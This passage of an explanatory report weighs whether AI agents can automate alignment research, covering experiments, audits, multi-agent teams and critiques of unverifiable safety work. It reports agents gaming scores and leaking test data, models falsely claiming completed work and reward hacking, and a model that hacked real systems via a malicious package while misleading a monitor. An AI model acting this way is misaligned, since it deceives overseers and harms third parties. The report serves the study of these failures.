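The researchers also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the worst of it from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking.

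| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method for prompt injection closed 86% of the gap to the safest possible audit score. For deception, the agents had closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks, which made the problem look nearly solved, but their winning method closed only 28% of the gap in the audit.

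Most of the improvement in the audits also came from moving up to the middle of the ranking. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a developer should stop optimising methods for a fault fairly early and use the compute to build more varied tests.

### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and had to follow the same rules as the agents. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

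The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. This is a severe handicap when the score is a geometric mean, because a promising method scores zero if it slightly worsens one benchmark. On three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. An agent with the same result would have seen the zero and changed its method. The revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), therefore calls the human ideas "one-shot", and neither version treats the contest as a direct comparison.

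The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three percentage points, the best method would appear about eight points better than it was. The methods differ in quality, so the actual effect may be smaller, but it favours whoever makes more attempts.

Anthropic's most striking figures also need careful reading. On deception, they compare the agents' best method, which closed 85% of the gap when averaged over several runs, with the average of six people's proposals, which closed 20%. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas, since they have more time, resources and incentive.

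The study also tested whether people could help by choosing the research direction. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. Both groups did about equally well. Both also began by reading the published literature, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

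That may also explain why varied starting points helped in April but made no difference in August. When five agents working on jailbreaks each began from a different human idea, they explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Most of the August faults had a well-known remedy, which the agents could find from almost any starting point. The April problem probably had no equally obvious solution, so stopping too early at self-training hurt the agents' results more.

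The August study shows convincingly that agents can make many competent attempts for little money. Running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the chips for training and scoring. One person working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

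### What the capability check could miss

Training that removes a fault can also make a model less useful. The August study therefore tested every model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

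With so few questions, the intervals are wide. A model that answers 60% of 300 questions correctly has an interval of about 54.5% to 65.5%. The trained model's interval is about equally wide, so its score has to fall to around 49% before the two intervals stop overlapping. With 200 questions, it has to fall further. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, depending on the test.

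There is good evidence that the check missed real losses. The selected methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but no single drop was large enough to fail the check. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The true probability is somewhat higher because several runs started from the same model, but chance is still a poor explanation. One method also lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points. The first version of the paper claimed that the methods preserved general capability, and the revised version says they "largely" preserved it.

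A developer would need about 16 times as many questions to detect drops of three points this way, since quadrupling precision takes 16 times the data. It could gain some of that precision without adding questions by comparing the two models question by question. Both models answer the same questions, so those they both get right or both get wrong needn't add to the uncertainty about the difference in their scores.

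### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments, one on a model with 32 billion parameters and one on a model with 72 billion. In each, twelve agents, each with eight H100 chips, spent a week trying to reduce ten faults at once, using scores from Petri. The average audit rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. Repairing one fault seldom made another much worse.

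The agents' main difficulty was making the models safer without making them refuse harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers rejected 73 of the 340 methods they scored, and 69 of those 73 made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 22 out of 100 overall, while one rejected method scored 48. A developer that had not measured refusals would have chosen the rejected method.

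More time would not have helped much. The agents found the best method for the 72-billion-parameter model with 80 hours, nearly half the week, remaining, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it. This happened with only twelve agents, far fewer than a paused developer could run.

#### Training an unfinished Claude

In the experiments so far, strong agents repaired weaker models, but a paused developer would eventually need its existing model to help align a more capable successor. To imitate this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

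Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

This is the most relevant result for a pause, because Anthropic went on to release the model. But the agent had been choosing its data by how well the model did in this audit, so the 65% partly measures how well the agent had learned to get good scores from Petri. Anthropic calls the agent's data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but the comparison covers only ten faults, and normal training has to deal with many more, including political bias. The two models were also almost equally capable, so the trial provides little evidence about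 a successor far more capable than its supervisor.

### How often agents gamed the score

After every run in the August study, an AI monitor read the record of the agent's work, including its reasoning. A second check by Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent built training data too much like the tests or described a forbidden method in misleading terms. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers reported none of them as results.

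The April study has no comparable count, but cheating was a more serious problem there. Agents found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that let them predict the correct answers without solving the intended problem, and they learned more from the scoring server than the researchers had meant to reveal. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

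A cheating rate of 2.4% would still be a problem during a pause. If agents produced 800,000 results in six months, more than 19,000 would involve cheating. Random samples would turn up some, but a developer mostly reads the results with the highest scores, and successful cheating raises scores. The true rate may also be higher, because the monitor depended on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. A scheming model would try hard to avoid detection, which Chen and colleagues say their agents did not do.

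The differences between the two studies suggest how to design the scoring. In the April study, agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they gradually learned about the test. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. In the August study, agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. The held-out data was stored under a separate user account that the agents' account could not read.

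A held-out test also has to come from a different source. In April, the researchers included harder or unfamiliar questions in their tests, but some methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed because the new questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

Telling agents about a held-out test may discourage the crudest cheating. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an independent study, asked coding agents to write a program to detect and segment passages in Quran recitation data. Some of them memorised the examples that determined their score. The memorising stopped after a paragraph was added to the instructions telling agents that there would be a held-out test. The study covered only twelve runs on one task, but such a notice is easy to add, and Chen and colleagues gave their agents one as well.

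### What a developer could copy

Anthropic has published the code for both studies, so another developer could start with a working system. The developer could reuse almost all of the frozen papers, code checks, separate scoring and use of several benchmarks for each fault without changes. It should add larger capability tests and a check for unnecessary refusals from the start. For an unfamiliar problem, it should also give its agents different starting points, which may not help but takes few extra resources.

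A developer would run out of good tests long before it ran out of agents. With 100,000 agents, it could run 20,000 teams of five, but it would not have 20,000 faults with several sound benchmarks for each. In August, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. At that rate, people would have to read about 250,000 items to check five benchmarks for each of 1,000 faults. Wen and colleagues also expect the main constraint on alignment research to shift from proposing ideas to designing tests.

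Some faults have no tests yet, perhaps because they are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI can't be measured directly. Agents can do the engineering for research that has no score, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports, but someone still has to judge whether the findings are any good.

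Other faults may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. The August agents could try about 150 methods in a run because each took half an hour to train and the tests were short. If each test takes three days, a team running them one at a time would finish about 60 in six months. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research, while capability research continues to get quicker feedback.

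Nobody has shown that the repairs would survive the rest of a production training process. Developers train their models for long periods with reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, which may teach a model to cheat or deceive again. The August study did not test whether this happens. A paused developer could test it by repairing an early version of its current model and then repeating the later stages of training, without training anything more capable than it already has. Each attempt would use part of the training cluster for as long as those stages lasted.

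## How agents perform on open-ended research

An agent doing open-ended research has no score to guide it, so it has to decide what evidence would settle a question, notice when an approach has failed, and judge whether the result is worth reporting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tested whether agents can do this. The team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results.

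### Two unpublished research questions

The papers were not yet online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is less reliable than this grading. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

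One question, from a paper co-written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was close to alignment. It concerned the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for GPUs and full web access. It could also start and supervise subagents. Its task was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

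The agents did the engineering themselves, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The main faults were in the choice of evidence and the conclusions. The first agent studied a few personality traits that it seemed to have picked by hand, with no clear reason. The second tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both papers were also very hard to read, and both exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

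Both agents settled on an approach too early. The first planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The second tested and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days supporting its negative result. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 budget.

More criticism would probably not have helped. A subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer's verdicts don't show it could recognise good research, because it reviewed only bad papers.

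The failed projects still produced some minor findings that interested the graders. In earlier research, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers had made it misbehave much more widely. The persona agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Agents could produce many such small results during a pause, but someone would need to pick them out.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, because an agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The very low scores and similar faults are stronger evidence than the number of rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also reran the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It found better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and again made no novel contribution.

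The design may have been somewhat harsh on the agents. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their reading. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent of mid-2026 could not be relied on to answer a question at this level. It is weak evidence about less ambitious projects and about the stronger models that a developer pausing now would have.

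### OpenAI's automated research intern

Agents do better on shorter tasks that a person has already defined. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

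OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks in that group without one. In some of these interventions, the researcher may have been changing the request rather than helping the agent.

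All of these figures come from OpenAI, which had announced the September goal a year earlier. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the open-ended research, where success is hardest to establish, so the results are better evidence about engineering than about research as a whole.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

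OpenAI also tests its models on problems that delayed its own researchers. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 41 real bugs in research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In the six tasks that concern alignment, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that researchers had found, without being told what to look for. GPT-5.5's median score on the whole set was 50.5%, not significantly better than its predecessor's. On 20 harder problems, which had each delayed a major project by at least a day, the best of three models scored 5.8%. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores are a better guide to which work is hard for agents than to what agents can do now.

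### Cheating and false claims of completion

An agent that fails is much less of a problem if it admits the failure. Developers test for this with coding tasks that have no honest solution. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 such a task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, according to OpenAI's system card. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the 29% is not an estimate of how often it lies about its work in general.

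Anthropic has also measured how often several models other than Claude Opus 4.7 cheat on tasks of this kind, both by default and when told not to. The figures below are from its system cards, as summarised by AllThings.How, the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *Reward Hacking*, a set of unofficial notes on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | By default | Told not to cheat |
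|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so each may be based on as few as 40 attempts. In that case, chance could easily explain the difference between 45% and 37.5%, but not Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5%. Telling a model not to cheat is easy and clearly worth doing, but cheating in one attempt in eight is still a high rate for a model that has been told not to.

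The problem continued in the next models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In one case described by Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although it had not done the work. METR found that the same model cheated on software tasks more than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

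Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating in their agents' logs and code. Their agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This is probably because these agents were free to report a negative result, whereas an agent given an impossible test can pass it only by cheating. Subagents did invent or misstate results five times. The main agent caught all five, but it had explicit instructions to check their work.

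In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes overselling, a less blatant form of the same behaviour. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper and run some further tests on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. The agent often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so, especially parts that were difficult and hard to check automatically. Its reports listed its achievements at length, sometimes with tick marks. Yet when Greenblatt asks an agent directly whether it has followed the full instructions, it typically says at once that it has not. A developer could automatically ask every agent this question, but the answers would become less reliable if training rewarded agents for saying yes.

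Greenblatt suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade has rewarded the agents for appearing to succeed. He does not think they are deliberately sabotaging his work. His evidence is mainly his own experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on tasks near the limit of their ability. Opus 4.6 was noticeably better. In April 2026, he thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. But he expects something similar to persist on conceptually confusing tasks where experts often disagree, which would include some of the most important questions in alignment.

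### Teams of agents

A paused developer would run its agents in large groups, and a group can behave less ethically than its members do alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with single agents on ten business-consulting tasks and two software projects. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

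In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and proposed financial-health programmes instead. Shen and colleagues report that the team planned to find customers in low-income areas, offer them loans that refinanced automatically, and minimise scrutiny from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

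Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks than teams did, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores on those tasks. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical. The records suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents emailed their concerns, colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. Similarly, if the agent in charge of a research team forgets to tell the others to keep test data out of training, an agent that is only trying to improve a score may train on it.

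None of the 12 tasks was research, and the difference in alignment between teams and single agents depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference almost vanished for the consulting tasks and one software project, but for the other software project it was as large as with the older model. Shen and colleagues found no general difference with the GPT models they tested. Teams are therefore not always less aligned than their members, but a developer can't infer that a team is safe from tests of a single agent.

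Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports other difficulties with larger groups. Anthropic gave groups of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished program. The share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. But all the games were bad, and putting one agent in charge made little difference.

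Groups of agents can also overlook facts that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, while facts held by individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of 400 trials, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In a research team, the overlooked fact might be one agent's failed replication. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, so this weakness may shrink quickly as models improve.

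Teams of agents work best when they can divide a task into independent parts. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 cooperating copies of Mythos Preview found 266 software vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much text and searched less code. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities for the same amount of text. The team found more because it searched more code. Broader coverage is also the benefit a developer could most reasonably expect from running many alignment agents.

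### How much of a researcher's job agents can do alone

OpenAI classifies its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. On the evidence above, agents can do most of the work of building code and datasets and running experiments alone. They can also do part of the study design, since the graders in the NeurIPS study found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. Agents are unreliable at deciding when to change course, drawing conclusions and writing up results.

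None of these studies measures how much of a researcher's time each kind of work takes. By Amdahl's law, if building and running experiments took 60% of that time and agents did all of it instantly, a project could go at most 2.5 times as fast. If it took 80%, the limit would be five times as fast.

False reports reduce the unsupervised share further. Suppose agents can do 80 of every 100 tasks, and falsely claim success on the other 20 at the same rate as GPT-5.5 did on its impossible task. They would report about 86 successes, of which nearly six, or 7%, would be false. No one could tell from the reports which six were false, so someone would also have to check the work that the agents had done properly.

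Interventions would be an even greater burden. If 100,000 agents each finished one four-to-eight-hour task a day and half of the tasks needed a single intervention, people would have to intervene 50,000 times a day. With 500 researchers, each would have to intervene about every five minutes of an eight-hour day, which would leave little time to understand each problem. Researchers could keep up if the developer organised agents so that one decision redirected hundreds of them, but each mistaken decision would then waste the work of all those agents.

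## Why critics doubt alignment research that humans cannot check

Some critics worry more about mistakes that survive every check than about agents skipping part of a project or reporting calculations they never did, which a person who reads the logs can usually discover. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving argue that a developer could carry out the whole plan in good faith, with agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone, and still deploy a dangerous model that it believes to be safe.

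### An argument that assumes no sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues consider three ways the plan could go wrong. Scheming agents could sabotage the research. The research could fail to find a way of aligning the next model, and the developer would know that it had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. Their argument concerns only the third. A scheming model might add to the problem by doing worse alignment work than it could while appearing to try, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

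The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. "Calibrated" means that if a developer gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them would in fact be scheming. If the next model will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

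The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, so researchers have to infer it from indirect measures.
2. Someone has to combine those measures into a single assessment, and this takes judgement.
3. Human judgement is systematically wrong about what the measures mean and about how to combine them.
4. A wrong assessment may come to light only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

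The only direct test of a model's safety is to release it and see whether it does harm, so the need for indirect measures is hard to dispute. These include honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately given a fault.

At present, people combine the evidence, sometimes informally by surveying the research staff. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this work and to write assessments in increasingly unfamiliar terms. The human researchers would end up reading the agents' reports, much as a funding body reads reports from its grantees.

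The claim about human judgement is the least secure of the four because it rests largely on an analogy with the history of science. Physicists have corrected their mistakes because they can test most hypotheses, while psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have corrected theirs less well. If alignment is more like psychology, most of its current results could be wrong without researchers being able to tell. But nobody has measured how often alignment researchers misread their results, and "systematically wrong" is a much stronger claim than "often unsure". Still, the burden of proof falls on the developer, who needs some positive reason to trust the judgement that a new model is safe.

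The last premise holds only for models above a certain level of capability. If a model is too weak to do lasting damage, a developer can release it, discover any mistakes and fix them. A paused developer is deciding whether to go beyond that level, where it may not be able to correct its mistakes.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

A report Anthropic published in September 2026 gives good evidence that the indirect measures can fail. It covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake in an outside partner's exercise.

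The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

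Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The audits had found milder cases of the same two faults, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing. But no test had combined a hacking exercise, conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real or simulated, and a task with no permitted solution. Each test may have been sound, but together they did not cover the situation in which the severe misalignment appeared.

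Mistakes in the investigation also support the premise about judgement. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, mainly because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. An agent-run search for transcripts with internet access had also missed some, including the one from the fourth incident. When Anthropic tested a new AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

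This evidence is limited because the models weren't scheming and the audits did not come from automated alignment research. The models stuck to their assigned tasks and didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic also found the gap and added tests for it, so correcting the problem afterward worked, at least where the damage was small.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took those actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore can't say with confidence what they would do on a real network, which is a familiar weakness of such tests.

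### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

People make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to find.

One reason for doubt is that training selects for human approval. When people grade a model's research, training tends to remove the mistakes graders notice and leave the ones they don't. More training can make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Human researchers also like approval, but it shapes them far less directly.

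Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent could name a file *scheming_test.py*, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knows to look for this can catch it easily. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model might recognise an agent's test from details that no reviewer would think to examine.

The agents' errors are likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share its biases. Even different models may share some biases if they were trained with the same automated grader.

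These problems get worse as the volume of research grows. More research contains more errors in total, and reviewers who have to read it quickly are less likely to catch them. It is also more likely to contain connections between results that nobody has noticed.

Finally, a method for aligning a very capable AI might depend on an argument that people can't follow. The argument could use concepts that humans don't have, or rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then have no way to find an error in it.

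Some of these reasons have more support than others. Correlated errors and a large volume of work follow from running many copies of one model. The concern that research will be selected for human approval fits users' reports that current agents oversell their work. The concern about arguments beyond human understanding remains speculative, since Anthropic's researchers could follow every method their agents devised in the April study on weak labels. A developer could also refuse to rely on any argument its staff didn't understand, although it might have to give up some correct ones.

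Bowkis and colleagues add that the damage would spread if agents began to design measures of alignment, because a subtle flaw in one measure would affect every later study that optimised against it.

The best reply is that human research has the same flaws. People share assumptions, defer to fashionable theories and misjudge evidence, and a developer that turned off its agents would still rely on human judgement about the next model. Bowkis and colleagues agree that both humans and agents make such errors, but they argue that agents' errors are harder to catch. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing equivalent bodies of research by humans and agents.

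Unlike with a human colleague, a developer can keep an agent's complete record and rerun its work with a single fact changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. So it remains plausible but unproven that agents' research is less reliable than people's. But equal reliability wouldn't make an assessment trustworthy, and would only give the developer a reason to doubt its own researchers' assessments too.

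### Ten papers with one assumption

Suppose a developer starts with a 50% estimate that its next model would be scheming. Its agents then write ten papers, each using a different test. Each paper comes out "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. All ten come out "safe". If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming is

0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) = 1 / (1 + 3¹⁰) ≈ 0.0017%

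That looks like overwhelming evidence. Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. The example Bowkis and colleagues give is the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the assumption is false, the tests can't detect scheming, and each paper comes out "safe" with probability 0.9 either way. A scheming model would then get ten "safe" results with probability

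0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A model that is not scheming would get them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of scheming is therefore 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.35), or about 9%. This is more than 5,000 times the first figure, even if none of the papers contains a mistake.

| Papers, all "safe" | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
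| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After about five papers, more of the same kind hardly reduce the risk, but different kinds of research do. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would be about 1%. A study that tested the single shared assumption and cut its chance of being false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about the same level. For a developer with 100,000 agents, either approach would be far more valuable than another thousand papers based on the original assumption.

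The numbers are invented, so they don't show how large the effect would be in practice. The example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the developer in it knows what the papers have in common. Real papers can share an unstated assumption, or a bias from the agents that wrote them or the people who reviewed them. Comparing papers in pairs won't find every such link, because three or more can depend on one another in ways that don't show up in any pair.

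The links can also change suddenly. If the next model learned gradient hacking, which means deliberately influencing how training changes it, every paper that had assumed it couldn't do this would fail at once.

A developer could try to simplify the problem by having an agent choose the few papers that matter most. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

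A cautious developer might instead refuse to let any amount of similar evidence push its risk estimate below, say, 5%. That is sensible, but the developer would be conceding that quantity alone can't justify a very low estimate, and quantity is the main thing a huge automated workforce provides. None of the replies considered here overcomes this objection, because it rests on probability and doesn't depend on whether agents are better or worse than people.

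### Plausible but worthless research

Reviewers could miss even unsubtle errors. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that catastrophe is most likely to come from "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is worthless. In his story, a company asks an AI of roughly human ability how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop. The company's alignment team has only worked on current models and doesn't recognize the slop. The company adopts the supposed solution, builds the superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

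Obvious precautions may fail in this scenario. A sycophantic AI may mainly supply clever arguments for the researchers' favourite ideas. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may give reassuring arguments whose gaps they can't see, because an argument that sounds good to them is much easier to find than a real solution. Even a test that correctly shows the AI isn't scheming is no evidence that the proposal works, since an honest AI can be wrong.

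The essay mainly argues against AI control, which tries to keep AIs from causing disasters even if they are scheming. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, replied that the essay describes its main limitations reasonably well, but that preventing scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research still deserves a substantial share of the effort. Both dangers can exist at once, and a developer would have to deal with both.

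*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that the underlying problem lies with the people who delegate the research. It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client see that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be in the client's position. If they can't recognise a failure, they won't know what to correct, and repeated attempts won't help. He recommends that people learn more about aligning AI smarter than themselves, and thinks even partial understanding would help.

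A reviewer of that essay replies that ideas are easier to understand than to invent. This holds for some alignment tasks but is doubtful for others. The reviewer thinks a developer could get some benefit from delegation if it moved one step at a time and reflected at length on each proposal. A reckless company might instead ask its AI for advice and receive a reckless plan. A pause makes the cautious approach more feasible, though a few months may not allow much reflection.

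Pointing to an AI's success in other fields may not answer the critics either. A comment under *The Case Against AI Control Research* explains that training reliably rewards correct answers only where graders can verify them. A company could therefore see its model solve old puzzles in physics while the same model produces slop in alignment.

The experiments of 2026 partly fit this pattern. Agents did very well on alignment problems with a score and badly on open-ended research. But the researchers who graded the open-ended papers weren't fooled, and slop that reviewers reject wastes only compute and time. Those graders, however, had already spent months on the same questions, so the experiment doesn't cover the dangerous case, which is a question that no reviewer has answered before. Wentworth's worry therefore remains serious for the hardest questions, although nobody has yet shown agents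 accidentally deceiving competent reviewers in this way.

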